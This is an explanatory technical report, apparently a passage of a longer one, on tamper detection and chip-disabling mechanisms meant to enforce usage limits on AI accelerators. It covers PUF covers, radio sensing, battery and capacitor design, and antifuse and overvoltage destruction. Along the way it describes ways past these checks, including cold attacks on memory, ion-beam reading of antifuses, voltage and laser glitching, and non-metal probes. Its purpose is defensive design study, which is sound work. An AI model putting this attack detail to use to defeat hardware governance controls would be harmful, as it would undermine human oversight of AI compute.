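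Petrie and Aarne estimate that generating a key from a PUF might take seconds, while active sensing can respond in closer to milliseconds. The prototype's measurement, at least, is faster than that estimate suggests. One pass over the cover takes about 0.04 seconds, and the averaged reading takes 0.384 seconds. Immler and colleagues think a custom chip that measures all the receivers in parallel could finish a pass in under 5 milliseconds. After the measurement, the device would still have to correct the errors and derive the key.

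While the device is running, the design does not rely on the key to detect tampering. It repeatedly checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits, which is much faster than measuring capacitance. It also compares each capacitance difference with its value at start-up and with the previous reading, to catch both gradual and sudden changes. If any total capacitance differs from the average by more than about 15%, it raises the alarm. The monitoring unit sends the main system a regular heartbeat signal and stops the signal when a check fails, so cutting the wire between them also causes an alarm.

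The key also remains exposed to probing whenever the device reads it. One proposed remedy is a PUF that can generate many different keys, so the device doesn't have to read out the same information repeatedly. Petrie and Aarne point out that this does not solve the problem by itself, because data encrypted with one key needs that same key every time. Probing the cover's electrodes directly would be harder, since a fine probe adds more than 20 fF of capacitance, over ten times the noise in a single reading.

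A PUF cover therefore lets a device protect secrets without a battery, but the device still needs sensors. A self-destructing accelerator may still need the battery too. Opening it while it is unpowered destroys the key but leaves the silicon intact, so the owner could then try to revive the chip with leaked firmware. Destroying the chip when it is opened would require stored energy and a sensor that was already running.

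### Radio reflections inside a case

A mesh has to cover every surface, which is difficult for something as large as a server. The Anti-Tamper Radio instead monitors the space inside a metal case. One antenna transmits signals, which reflect off the walls and components before another antenna receives them. The strength of the received signal at each frequency forms a fingerprint of the interior, which changes when an object enters or moves.

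In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues measured this fingerprint at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. At each frequency, they calculated 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²), where *a* is the current signal amplitude and *b* is the reference amplitude. The result is 0 when the two are equal and approaches 1 as they diverge. The system averages the results over all frequencies and compares that average with its threshold.

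A robot simulated probing by lowering metal needles through ready-made holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected needles just 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm inside. The team then spent ten days testing a working Dell server whose processors alternated between idling and full load, using a needle 1 mm thick, inserted 40 mm deep. Before this test, the team took 300 readings of normal operation and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most.

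With a threshold that no normal reading crossed, laboratory equipment detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, depending on the day. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108. These rates somewhat overstate how well the method works. The team set the threshold using normal readings from the same ten days, which guaranteed that there would be no false alarms. It also left out 53 of the 170 positions where a needle could enter, nearly all of them in a part of the server that the antennas covered poorly.

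Areas near the case walls are also hard to monitor because the radio field is weak there. Even in the empty box, a needle became noticeable only once it was about 10 mm inside. Staat and colleagues expect the underside of the server's main circuit board to be open to attack because it sits near the bottom of the case.

All the needles were metal, which reflects radio waves well. The team suggests that an attacker could instead use a plastic needle to carry a very thin wire or a small metal tip. Both would disturb the signal much less, and the published detection rates do not apply to them.

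In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues examined how a moving fan affects the threshold. They used a desktop computer and a 0.3 mm needle. Their signal was only 20 megahertz wide, because the original system's 7-gigahertz-wide signal could interfere with other radio services. They also installed a panel of 64 small reflectors that a computer can switch individually to change how the signals travel through the case.

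| Reflector settings | Fan when the threshold was set | Fan during the test | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | Off | On | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | On | 0% | 77% |
| Optimised | On | On | 0% | 23% |

With random settings, the alarm was almost useless when the fan was on. It either flagged normal readings as attacks or, after the team raised the threshold, missed three-quarters of the needles. For the optimised settings, an algorithm searched for a reflector pattern that left the signal little affected by the fan. The system then performed as well as it had with the fan off, but it still missed almost a quarter of intrusions, so it would need other sensors to back it up.

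The reflectors also help against an attacker who uses a replica of the computer to work out how a needle changes the signal, then transmits another signal to cancel the change. If the reflector settings are random and secret, the attacker does not know what to cancel. When the team simulated this attack using measured data, a system with a signal 320 megahertz wide missed fewer than 10% of needles. The team left it to future work to combine random settings for security with optimised settings for the fan.

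### A mesh that moves

Götte and Scheuermann's inertial HSM spins a cheap, coarse mesh around the hardware it protects, which makes the mesh hard to touch. To bridge or cut the mesh's tracks, an attacker has to stop the mesh or build a tool that rotates with it.

An accelerometer on the rotating part detects any attempt to slow it down. The sensor measures centrifugal acceleration, which equals *ω*²*r*, where *ω* is the rotation speed and *r* is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute and 10 cm from the axis, this is more than 100 times the acceleration of gravity. Because the speed is squared, halving it cuts the reading to a quarter. The alarm threshold can therefore be far from both the noise and ordinary disturbances. Even severe earthquakes rarely shake the ground with more than a tenth of the acceleration of gravity.

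To stay within a 5 mm window for ten seconds on a mesh with a 10 cm radius, a tool that follows the mesh would have to match its speed to within about 0.05 revolutions per minute. The tool would then have to cut an opening large enough for a stationary probe, since the protected hardware inside does not rotate. Götte and Scheuermann consider this attack infeasible, but they did not test their prototype against it.

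The prototype exceeded 1,000 revolutions per minute, though it vibrated and had to be clamped to a workbench. Readings from a commercial car accelerometer closely matched the calculated values. The mesh is weakest at its axis, where it moves slowly and the hollow shaft passes through. A second rotating disc inside could make an attack there harder, but it would add moving parts and another monitoring circuit. The gaps in a rotating mesh would let cooling air through, which makes the idea attractive for hot hardware.

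### Sensors on the chip and its wiring

Detection can also take place on the chip package, where an attacker has less room to work. Chip designers can run a fine mesh through the top layers of wiring, above the circuits it protects, but an attacker can avoid the mesh by probing the chip from the back. Staat and colleagues cite work by Clemens Helfmeier and others, who bypassed the tamper detection of integrated circuits this way. The sensor die on the back of AMD's Versal TR chips guards against such attacks.

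Another option is to cover the chip with a coating that contains randomly distributed particles. The chip measures the coating's capacitance to derive a key. Immler and colleagues note that such a coating does not address attacks while the chip is running. It also leaves the circuit board exposed, and a manufacturer would need specially coated versions of every chip on the board.

Petrie and Aarne would place a chip-scale enclosure inside a larger one. Another advantage of the chip-scale enclosure is that a manufacturer could add it early in the supply chain.

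Other circuits detect the probe rather than the hole. A probe that touches a wire changes the wire's electrical properties, which the device can measure. According to Shaygan Tabar and colleagues, one research group has used this change to detect probes on circuit board lines, and another has measured a programmable chip's power supply network to detect added resistors and polishing of the chip package. Columbia University and Intel have also developed a probe-detection circuit. Such circuits could help protect the memory buses that recent attacks tapped, but a laser can read signals from the silicon without touching the wire.

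*Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) proposes adding shape-memory materials to the package. Tampering deforms these materials, which leaves a permanent mark without using power. The deformation could also block access to critical circuits by pushing parts out of alignment. A visible mark is evidence of tampering, but it cannot trigger a self-destruct mechanism on its own.

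### Light, temperature, voltage and radiation

Some attacks change the conditions around the hardware without breaking a mesh. The IBM 4758 had temperature and radiation sensors to protect its key memory, because extreme cold or radiation can make memory keep its contents after the power is cut. Light sensors inside a case can detect when someone opens it, although an attacker who knows about them can work in the dark. Petrie and Aarne suggest voltage and laser detectors, as well as sensors for the rate of temperature change, which could detect rapid cooling before the hardware became dangerously cold.

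Temperature sensors usually trigger an alarm when the reading leaves a fixed range. A wider range lets an attacker heat or cool the device more without detection, but a narrower one restricts where the owner can use it. IBM specifies its 4765 module for operation between 10 °C and 35 °C. HP's Atalla Ax160 raises a tamper alarm below −20 °C or above 100 °C, according to Garb and colleagues. An enclosure around a GPU would have to accept temperatures well above 35 °C, which makes it harder to distinguish a heat attack from a cooling failure.

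No single sensor covers every route into the device, so Petrie and Aarne propose a distributed network of sensors, each able to trigger the response independently. An attacker can then no longer disable detection at a single point, but each added sensor brings more false alarms unless the response requires signals from several.

### How close the tests come to a GPU

The prototypes protected hardware that was much smaller or cooler than a modern data-centre GPU, which can give off 1,200 watts. The PUF covers were mounted on a test board whose measurement system used 0.6 watts. The radio tests used a desktop computer and an old server with two Intel processors. The inertial prototype has room for one or two Raspberry Pis, which are credit-card-sized computers.

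Heat and moving air caused the largest errors in the published tests. Raising a PUF cover to 60 °C moved its values by several times the alarm threshold, and a single fan kept the radio from detecting intrusions until the team tuned the reflectors. A designer therefore cannot copy a threshold from these prototypes to an accelerator. They would have to measure the normal variation of the complete, enclosed machine at idle and at full load, over months and across many units, and then repeat the drilling and probing tests at the threshold this variation allows.

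## Powering, arming and timing the response

An alarm passes through several circuits before it has any effect. A comparator checks the sensor's reading against the threshold, and decision logic determines whether to respond. A firing circuit then closes a switch, which either drains the key memory or releases stored energy into the chip. An attacker who disables any of these circuits may stop the response. They must all work even if someone has unplugged, chilled or partly dismantled the accelerator.

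### Firing before the attacker reaches the switch

Petrie and colleagues want the mechanism to disable the accelerator before an intruder can disable the logic that enforces its rules. The firing circuit sits behind the same mesh as that logic, so a tool that breaks the mesh may be only millimetres from the circuit. An intruder who reaches the circuit before it fires can cut the wire to the switch or drain the stored energy. The whole response must therefore finish before the tool can get from the mesh to the circuit.

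For example, a drill that advances 10 mm per second crosses a 5 mm gap in half a second. The PUF cover's averaged reading takes 0.384 seconds, which is most of that time, so the response would have to rely on the cover's faster check for broken tracks.

IBM's 4758 bank module responds to tampering entirely in hardware, without needing a working main processor. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001) rejects a software response as unreliable and too slow. The circuit described in *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) connects the key memory's power pin to ground and holds the rest of the module in reset. It also electrically isolates the data, address and control lines, because current could otherwise flow back through them and keep the memory powered.

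In a prototype from Cryptech, an open HSM project, a battery-powered microcontroller takes control of the key memory and overwrites it with zeros. This method doesn't depend on how quickly the memory loses its data without power, but the microcontroller has to keep running until it finishes.

Even a hardware response can fail if it waits for a clock, the regular signal that times a digital circuit's steps. In experiments reported in *Chypnosis* (2025), a drop in supply voltage stopped a chip's clock. The sensor detected this, but the circuit never overwrote the secrets. Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues explain in *Chypothermia* (2026) that waiting for the next clock signal can make a response too slow, and that circuits that clear the data without a clock react faster.

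Experiments have shown that extreme cold can stop clocks and disable sensors while the chip keeps its data. In a test on OpenTitan, a root-of-trust design, the alarm never triggered and the key was not erased. A sensor that heats itself to stay at its normal temperature withstood the attack. The experiments used programmable chips, but an accelerator's alarm would also need a response path that works without a clock and sensors that still work in the cold.

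### Erasing a key by draining its memory

Key memory is usually static RAM (SRAM), which stores each bit in a pair of small circuits that hold each other in a fixed state while they have power. Once the power stops, the charge leaks away through the transistors. *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature* (Hoque, Halseide and colleagues) approximates the time a bit survives as *C*Δ*V* / *I*, where *C* is the capacitance that holds the charge, Δ*V* is the voltage it can lose before the bit becomes unreadable, and *I* is the leakage current. Leakage falls steeply as the chip gets colder, so cold memory keeps its data for longer.

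In *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM* (2002), Skorobogatov tested eight memory chips made between 1987 and 2000. In *Hardware Security Implications of Reliability, Remanence, and Recovery in Embedded Memory* (2018), he tested memory built into microcontrollers. The studies define data loss slightly differently, but cold has a large effect in both.

| Memory | Data survives at room temperature | Data survives in the cold |
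|---|---|---|
| Eight separate chips, power pin grounded | 12 ms to 3.5 s | Longer; varies widely by chip |
| Same chips, power pin left unconnected | 37 ms to 13.1 s | Longer; varies widely by chip |
| Texas Instruments microcontroller (Skorobogatov) | About 8 ms | Seconds at −30 °C |
| Motorola microcontroller (Skorobogatov) | About 0.5 s | Minutes at −30 °C |
| Newer Texas Instruments microcontroller (Hoque and colleagues) | About 24 ms on average | Almost all data intact after 600 ms at −25 °C |

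A partly erased key may still be useful to an attacker. If 90% of a 128-bit key survives, about 2^58 candidates remain. Skorobogatov calculated that 10,000 fast computers could search them in six hours. If 80% survives, the number rises to about 2^88, and the same computers would need hundreds of thousands of years. He therefore treats a key as safe once at least 20% of its bits are corrupted.

Many devices treat any temperature below −20 °C as tampering, a rule that dates from the 1980s. Skorobogatov found it unreliable. Several of the chips he tested kept data for dangerously long above that temperature, while others had to be cooled to −50 °C or below to keep 80% of their data for a minute. He writes that some chips kept that much for a minute even at room temperature, but this seems to conflict with his table, where the longest room-temperature time is 13.1 seconds.

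It is also unclear whether newer memory loses data faster. *Tamper Resistance* reports that data seems to last longer as chip features shrink. Hoque and colleagues found the reverse in three chips from one manufacturer, with the 90-nanometre chip losing data fastest and the 250-nanometre chip slowest. Leakage may explain both results, since Skorobogatov's low-power chips leaked the least current and retained data longest, whatever their age. An accelerator's designer would have to measure how long the actual key memory retains data when cold, using chips from several production batches.

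A circuit that briefly drives the supply voltage below zero could erase data much faster than one that just switches the power off. When Skorobogatov tested this on microcontrollers in 2018, a 5-microsecond pulse wiped every one, even in the cold, where the data would otherwise have lasted for minutes. The chips had features of 350 nanometres or more, so the test needs to be repeated on modern ones.

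The switch also has to act on the right supply. Modern chips divide their power into separate domains, and *SRAM Has No Chill* describes an attack that exploits this separation to recover secrets from on-chip memory. Cutting an accelerator's main power therefore doesn't guarantee that its keys are gone. Draining the memory also doesn't remove a value that years of storage have burned in, so the 4758's software periodically inverts the stored bits.

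Draining can erase a few keys but not everything an accelerator holds. Dyer and colleagues write that no tamper-responding hardware can guarantee enough power to erase flash memory, which keeps its contents without electricity, so the 4758 encrypts what it stores there and erases only the key. The same method would suit model weights in HBM, because overwriting 288 gigabytes at 3 terabytes per second, roughly the memory speed of an H100, would take about a tenth of a second and require a working accelerator. Encrypting all HBM traffic would avoid the need to overwrite the weights, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would use about 11% of an H100's computing power.

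### When the power goes off

An owner or thief can unplug an accelerator before opening it. Some security devices don't detect tampering while they are unplugged. According to Thales' *Security in Operation*, one of the company's USB modules enables tamper detection when the unit is powered on, and epoxy protects the components that hold the keys. That may be enough for a device whose keys are inaccessible while it is off. But a self-destruct mechanism that worked only while the accelerator was plugged in would fail, because the owner could unplug the accelerator and then remove its usage limits.

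*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests PUF enclosures as a way to avoid batteries. These enclosures protect only the keys, so a self-destructing accelerator would still need a battery.

Battery life depends mainly on how much power the sensors draw. A simple mesh monitor might draw 20 microamps, which a 1,000 milliamp-hour cell could supply for 50,000 hours, or about 5.7 years, ignoring ageing. The measurement system for the PUF cover used 0.6 watts, which would drain the same cell, at 3 volts, in five hours.

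Measuring less often would make the cell last longer. One pass over the cover takes about 0.04 seconds and uses 0.024 joules, and the cell holds about 10,800 joules, enough for 450,000 passes. That is five days at one pass per second or ten months at one per minute, ignoring the energy used between passes. But a minute between readings gives an attacker plenty of time to drill through the cover. An unplugged accelerator would probably have to rely on a simpler sensor than an accelerator in use.

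Designers have to decide what happens when a module's battery runs down. Thales' *Tamper Events*, which covers another of its modules, lists battery removal and depletion as events that always decommission the module. Card removal and extreme temperatures do so only if the customer has chosen that policy. Entrust's Solo XC module can't act on a removed or failed battery until mains power returns. If the security processor then fails to start, the module never erases its unprotected secrets. Customers have to watch for a Morse code light signal confirming the erasure, and physically destroy the module if it doesn't appear.

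Petrie and colleagues would trigger the response when both external and battery power are lost. The circuit needs energy to fire, so it must trigger when the battery voltage is low, before the battery is dead. IBM says its 4769, a later relative of the 4758, gives a warning below 2.75 volts and treats its batteries as dead below 2.0 volts. The warning gives staff time to replace the batteries, but an accelerator forgotten in a warehouse would destroy itself when its battery ran low.

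The 4769 uses two coin cells, according to IBM's *Replacing coprocessor batteries*. Before replacing them, staff power the card through a USB cable, because any loss of power erases its protected memory. Petrie and colleagues suggest putting the battery outside the enclosure if space is short or the battery will need replacing. A 2015 message on the Cryptech mailing list proposed using a large battery outside to run the sensors, and a coin cell inside only to detect the loss of the outer supply and erase the keys. Cutting the outer battery's wires would then trigger the response.

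### Storing the energy to destroy a chip

Erasing a key takes very little energy, but damaging a chip may require a strong burst. A coin cell stores plenty of energy but releases it slowly, whereas a capacitor can release its energy almost at once. Petrie and Aarne suggest charging large capacitors during normal operation and discharging them into critical parts of the chip when tampering is detected.

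A capacitor stores energy *E* = ½*CV*², so a 10-millifarad capacitor at 48 volts, for example, holds ½ × 0.01 × 48² = 11.5 joules. A coin cell supplying 3 milliamps at 3 volts would take about 21 minutes to deliver that much energy, so the capacitor has to be full before the attack begins.

The capacitor also has to stay charged while the accelerator is unplugged. If it leaks 20 microamps at 48 volts, replacing the lost charge would draw at least 320 microamps from a 3-volt cell. The sensor draws another 20 microamps, and the combined load would cut the battery's life from 5.7 years to about four months.

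The designer could instead let the capacitor's voltage fall and have it fire before the voltage is too low to do the damage. If the damage took 8 joules, the capacitor in this example would have to fire before it dropped below 40 volts. Either way, an accelerator stored without power for long enough destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. A method of destruction that needs less energy would help more than a larger battery.

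### One decision circuit or many

A central decision circuit can compare signals from several sensors and ignore a faulty one. But an attacker who disables that circuit, or cuts its connection to the firing circuit, defeats every sensor at once. Petrie and colleagues suggest sensors that can each trigger the self-destruct on their own, which removes this single point of failure but causes more false alarms.

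To illustrate the trade-off, suppose three sensors fail independently, each with a 0.1% chance per year of developing a fault that looks like an alarm and a 10% chance of missing a given intrusion.

| Rule for firing | False response per year | Intrusion missed |
|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 0.1% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| At least two of three | 0.0003% | 2.8% |

Letting any one of the three sensors trigger the response gives the best protection, while requiring two to agree gives the fewest false responses. Real sensors won't be fully independent, however. A cooling failure could set off all three, and deep cold could disable them all. Three different kinds of sensor would share fewer of these weaknesses than three of the same kind.

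Separate sensors still have a single point of failure if they share a capacitor or a firing wire. Each sensor would need its own capacitor and wire, placed close to the part they are meant to damage. Voting has the same weakness if only one circuit counts the votes, so several firing circuits could each receive all the sensor signals and count separately. A designer could also let any one sensor trigger erasure of the keys but require two to destroy the chip. That would make most false alarms recoverable, though an intruder who disabled all but one sensor would keep a working accelerator.

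### When the mechanism goes live

Once a module is armed, its sensors can detect tampering and trigger the response. IBM armed the 4758 at the factory. As the last step of manufacturing, each module generated its own secret signing key inside the protected memory, and an outside authority certified the matching public key. Opening the module later destroyed the secret key. If the tamper response worked, a module that could still produce valid signatures had therefore not been opened since it was armed.

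Smith and Weingart considered it too risky to arm the module after delivery. They feared that someone could open, modify and reassemble a module well enough to fool trained analysts, and that the customer who unpacked it might be the attacker. But a module armed before shipping had to stay within its safe temperature range all the way to the customer. IBM allows the 4769 to be shipped at temperatures down to −34 °C, but aircraft holds can reach −40 °C, according to *Tamper Resistance*.

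An accelerator passes through more hands than a bank module before it is complete, which gives the designer more choices:

| Arming point | What remains exposed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip packaging | The chip before and during packaging | The sensors, battery and stored energy must survive board assembly |
| End of board assembly | Packaged chips on their way to the board factory | The armed board must survive shipping |
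| Installation | The whole accelerator until it is installed | The owner may have altered or diverted it already |

Arming the mechanism in stages could make shipping safer. The accelerator would travel with key erasure active and the destruct circuit uncharged, then charge the circuit at installation. A thief who opened it in transit would get a chip without keys, though leaked firmware might make it usable again. If the design uses a separate rule-checking processor, interception before the two chips are joined is also a risk, unless each accelerator can run only with its own processor.

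### Disarming for service

Technicians sometimes need to open protected hardware. Entrust lets customers disable tamper detection on its Connect module through a menu, but doing so resets the module to its factory state. Restoring the keys then requires a set number of administrators' smart cards. Replacing a fan tray or power supply doesn't trigger the alarm, so these routine repairs don't require disabling it.

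This arrangement protects secrets because the module has none left by the time anyone opens it. It wouldn't protect a usage limit, since an accelerator's owner could disarm the mechanism, discard the keys and remove the limit. Someone other than the owner would have to authorise disarming. One option is to reuse the flexHEG rule for firmware updates, which requires signatures from a set number of authorised parties.

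Each signed disarm order could name one accelerator, include a fresh random number from it to prevent reuse, and expire after a short time. The accelerator would verify the signatures, erase its keys, discharge its capacitors and stay blocked until someone resealed and recertified it. A technician with access to the open enclosure could tamper with the hardware that enforces this block, so the work would have to take place somewhere the other parties trust. A stolen set of signing keys, or a flaw in the code that checks the signatures, would let an attacker disarm accelerators without touching a sensor. Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody can open once it is closed.

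IBM faced a similar problem with modules that had erased their keys by accident, for example after a bungled battery change. Smith and Weingart say it is basically impossible to distinguish such a module from one that an attacker has opened and rebuilt, because the secrets that would prove the difference are gone. They designed a way to revive a module under a new certificate that could record its history, but IBM's support team judged the risk of a mistake too high and chose not to offer this option.

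## Ways to disable the chip permanently

Self-destruct leaves a chip unable to compute, whereas zeroization erases its secrets but leaves the intruder with a working accelerator. Designers have proposed several methods, which differ in what they destroy, how fast they act, whether anyone can undo the damage, whether the chip needs a new design, and how much they endanger people nearby.

### What an accelerator can do without its keys

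The 2024 flexHEG design responded to tampering by both wiping the secrets and disabling the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview of the proposal, makes wiping the standard response and permanent disabling optional. The secrets include the private key that the chip uses to sign claims about its work. Without that key, the accelerator can't prove those claims to an inspector, and other protected accelerators can refuse to exchange data with it.

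These losses hardly matter to an owner who has left the agreement, because the owner no longer has to satisfy inspectors and can connect the opened accelerators to one another with ordinary software.

Losing a PUF key has much the same effect. Encrypting the firmware with that key doesn't prevent the chip from being reused once a rogue employee leaks a copy of the firmware. The leaked copy would pass the manufacturer's signature check because its signature is genuine. If a separate processor enforces the usage rules, the owner needs only unmodified firmware after taking that processor out of the circuit.

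An attacker may not need a rogue employee to obtain the copy. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the RP2350, a cheap Raspberry Pi microcontroller that loads its firmware from separate memory and can decrypt it with a key stored on its own die. The team showed that an attacker could extract such a key from a single chip with a day of preparation and a few hours on a focused ion beam machine. A university lab rents one out for about $200 an hour, or roughly twice that with an operator. An accelerator is far more complex and might take much longer, but the attacker would need to succeed only once.

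Petrie and Aarne mention that the accelerator's tuned coefficients could also be encrypted. If these calibration values differed from chip to chip, values copied from one accelerator wouldn't suit another. An attacker who obtained the tuning procedure could still work out new values for each chip.

The designer also has to prevent anyone from repeating the factory set-up, called enrolment. A damaged cover may still produce a key, though not the original one. If the chip allows a second enrolment, an attacker can encrypt the leaked firmware with the new key and keep using the chip. To refuse a second enrolment, the chip needs a permanent record of the first, which an antifuse can provide.

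### Antifuses in the compute logic

An antifuse is two conductors separated by a thin insulating layer. It starts as an open connection, and a high voltage closes it permanently by rupturing the insulation and shorting the conductors together. Zonenberg and colleagues cite programming voltages of roughly 6 to 10.5 volts. Modern versions use the same insulation as ordinary transistors, so a factory can make them without extra production steps. This insulation can be as thin as 1 nanometre. In the RP2350, each antifuse is a modified transistor whose insulation is thin at one end and thicker elsewhere. The programming voltage is high enough to break the thin part but too low to harm the rest.

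A single antifuse can record an event. To disable an accelerator, Petrie and colleagues propose spreading thousands or millions of one-time programmable bits across the chip. They would alter components such as the multiplication circuits so that each stops working when its bit is set. Nearby capacitors would supply the energy to set the bits when the tamper alarm is triggered or the power fails.

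Petrie and Aarne call this approach highly effective, but it has to be part of the chip's original design, so nobody can add it to an existing accelerator.

Other kinds of permanent memory look easier to undo than antifuses. Flash memory stores a bit as trapped electric charge, which an attacker might restore by depositing electrons. An ordinary fuse is a thin link that melts under a large current, leaving a gap that an attacker could perhaps bridge by depositing metal with an ion beam machine. A ruptured antifuse has no charge to restore, and repairing it would probably mean cutting the wire that leads to the short, because a nanometre of insulation is hard to replace inside a finished chip.

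The voltage source is another weak point. The RP2350 programs its antifuses with a charge pump, an on-chip circuit that builds up a high voltage by switching small capacitors back and forth. The switching needs a clock, and experiments have shown that cold or a drop in supply voltage can stop a chip's clock. Capacitors already charged to the programming voltage would not need a clock.

An intruder could still try to drain or disconnect those capacitors. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes reversible off-switches whose antifuses don't have this problem, because a trusted facility can program them before delivery. A self-destruct mechanism can't avoid the problem this way, because it has to program its antifuses during the attack.

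### What the RP2350 attacks showed

Raspberry Pi held a public competition to break the RP2350's security. *Security through Transparency* describes five successful attacks, which have very different consequences for a self-destruct mechanism.

To read antifuses, Zonenberg and colleagues dissolved the chip's package in acid, polished away most of the wiring above the antifuses and removed the last layer with an ion beam. They then scanned the exposed contacts with the same beam, which deposits charge. A contact attached to a programmed antifuse drains the charge and looks bright, while the others hold the charge and look dark. Reading 4,096 bits took about an hour after the initial preparation. Each contact serves two antifuses, so a bright spot shows that at least one of them is programmed but not which one.

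That is a serious weakness for anyone who stores keys in antifuse memory, which suppliers had long advertised as almost impossible to read. It doesn't affect a self-destruct mechanism, because the antifuses there hold no secret and an intruder who reads them learns only that the chip has been disabled.

Reading antifuses is also much easier than repairing them, because the team could destroy the chip's wiring to reach them, while a repair has to leave enough wiring intact for the chip to run. The attack did not return any antifuse to its open state, and Zonenberg and colleagues describe programming as irreversible.

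When the team tried to thin a sample with argon ions, every antifuse in the array became programmed. An intruder who used this technique on an armed accelerator could trigger the damage they hoped to prevent. A careful intruder could probably avoid this by milling small areas with the focused ion beam, which did not appear to change the stored data.

Other attacks from the competition are more worrying. The attackers re-enabled processor cores and debugging ports that the chip's settings had disabled. They did this without resetting any antifuses, by briefly disturbing the chip with voltage changes, magnetic pulses or laser light. A chip that reads its permanent settings at start-up can act on a wrong value if someone disturbs it at the right moment.

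An accelerator would have the same weakness if its antifuses fed one central check, such as control logic that reads a "disabled" bit at start-up to determine whether the chip may run. An attacker could disturb this check each time the accelerator starts, without changing the bit. Once someone had worked out the timing, a small circuit might do this automatically on thousands of accelerators. A safer design would have each antifuse short a signal inside the circuit it disables, because there would then be no central check to disturb.

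### Whether repair could work at scale

Petrie and colleagues leave open whether an automated focused ion beam machine could repair antifuses quickly. The answer depends heavily on how many there are. Suppose a machine needed one minute for each repair and cost $200 an hour:

| Antifuses to repair | Machine time per chip | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.5 days | $17,000 |
| 100,000 | 69 days | $330,000 |
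| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | $3.3 million |

A data-centre GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars, so repairing 5,000 antifuses might be worthwhile, especially for a state that can't buy replacement GPUs, but no one could afford to repair a million. The proposal's "thousands or millions" of antifuses therefore includes some designs that an attacker could afford to repair.

An attacker may not need to repair the damage from every antifuse. Chipmakers routinely sell large chips with some faulty sections switched off, and an accelerator with half of its multiplication circuits working could still train models. Shared wiring would help the attacker more, because a single cut could undo a thousand antifuses that all acted through one control wire. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how many separate repairs it takes to recover a useful amount of computing power, which can be far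 fewer than the number of antifuses.

Each repair also risks damaging something else. If one repair in a thousand ruined the chip, fewer than 1% of chips would survive 5,000 repairs.

Petrie and colleagues suggest placing the antifuses far from the chip's surface. Antifuses that use transistor insulation already sit beneath the wiring on the chip's front, but an attacker can thin the silicon and approach from the back. To find out whether an attacker could repair a disabled chip, researchers would have to program antifuses in a chip with features as fine as an accelerator's, then try to restore its circuits. Reading the antifuses in the RP2350, a simple chip made with 40-nanometre technology, is a far weaker test.

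### Overvoltage

A surge from charged capacitors can permanently disable the chip without requiring new silicon. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting because it takes only fairly simple additions to the surrounding circuits. The surge works much like programming an antifuse, but it can rupture the insulation of any transistor it reaches.

The surge must reach enough transistors and last long enough to ruin them. An accelerator that uses 1,200 watts at about 1 volt draws roughly 1,200 amps. A 10-millifarad capacitor at 48 volts holds 0.48 coulombs of charge, enough to supply that current for only 0.4 milliseconds. The current would be higher during a surge, though stopping the chip's clock first would reduce what the transistors draw. The capacitors that smooth the chip's supply would also absorb some of the charge.

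Modern chips have separate power domains, so a surge on one supply might destroy the memory interface but leave the compute cores unharmed. That damage might make the accelerator useless, but it would be hard to confirm this from the outside. The designer would have to choose supplies that feed circuits no one can replace or bypass.

Because the capacitors in a retrofit are outside the chip, their connections are exposed once an intruder gets through the enclosure. Antifuses with their own energy stores nearby would give the intruder less to attack. Petrie and Aarne present no test of overvoltage on an accelerator, so how much stored energy the method needs remains unknown.

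### A key circuit that destroys itself

*3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction* (Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell, is the closest published demonstration of overvoltage on modern silicon. It describes a PUF that can ruin its own circuits. Unlike a PUF cover, this PUF is built into the silicon, and it derives its key from small differences between transistors. Reports that researchers had cloned another type of silicon PUF with an electron microscope led Hunt-Schroeder to make the circuits.

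*Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024) describes two kinds of damage that the chip causes by raising the voltage on the lines that lead to the circuits generating the key's bits. The higher voltage increases the current through the longest of the fine wires. This current pushes metal atoms out of place, an effect called electromigration, until gaps open and the wires stop conducting. The higher voltage also breaks down the transistors' insulation, because the transistors are built for less than 1 volt but receive 2.5 volts. The insulation then conducts, and the transistors fail.

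Using both effects makes it less likely that part of the key will survive. For example, a wire that is too short for electromigration may still connect to a transistor that fails.

*Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* (Harper) reports that the demonstration used a 3-nanometre test chip. This technology is more relevant than the RP2350's, and the result shows that 2.5 volts can permanently damage transistors of this size. It doesn't show how quickly a surge would destroy a whole accelerator, which matters as much as the voltage for a tamper response. Moore describes the insulation failure as accelerated ageing and gives no duration.

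According to Marvell, the keys self-destruct, so headlines about chips that destroy themselves overstate the damage. Hunt-Schroeder told the Vermont newspaper Seven Days that the damage makes the chip inoperable, but this is true only of functions that depend on the key. If an accelerator used this PUF, its compute cores and memory would survive, and an owner with leaked firmware could try to revive it, as after zeroization.

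Nobody can enrol a new key in a ruined PUF, which is an advantage over erasure. The method also creates little hazard, since the damage stays inside the chip and produces no visible smoke. When Seven Days interviewed them, Hunt-Schroeder and Xia had applied for a patent but didn't know when they would bring the technology to market. They suggested that a chip could destroy itself when someone tampers with its metal case, or that owners could command it to do so before recycling a device.

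### Nanothermite and pyrotechnic microdevices

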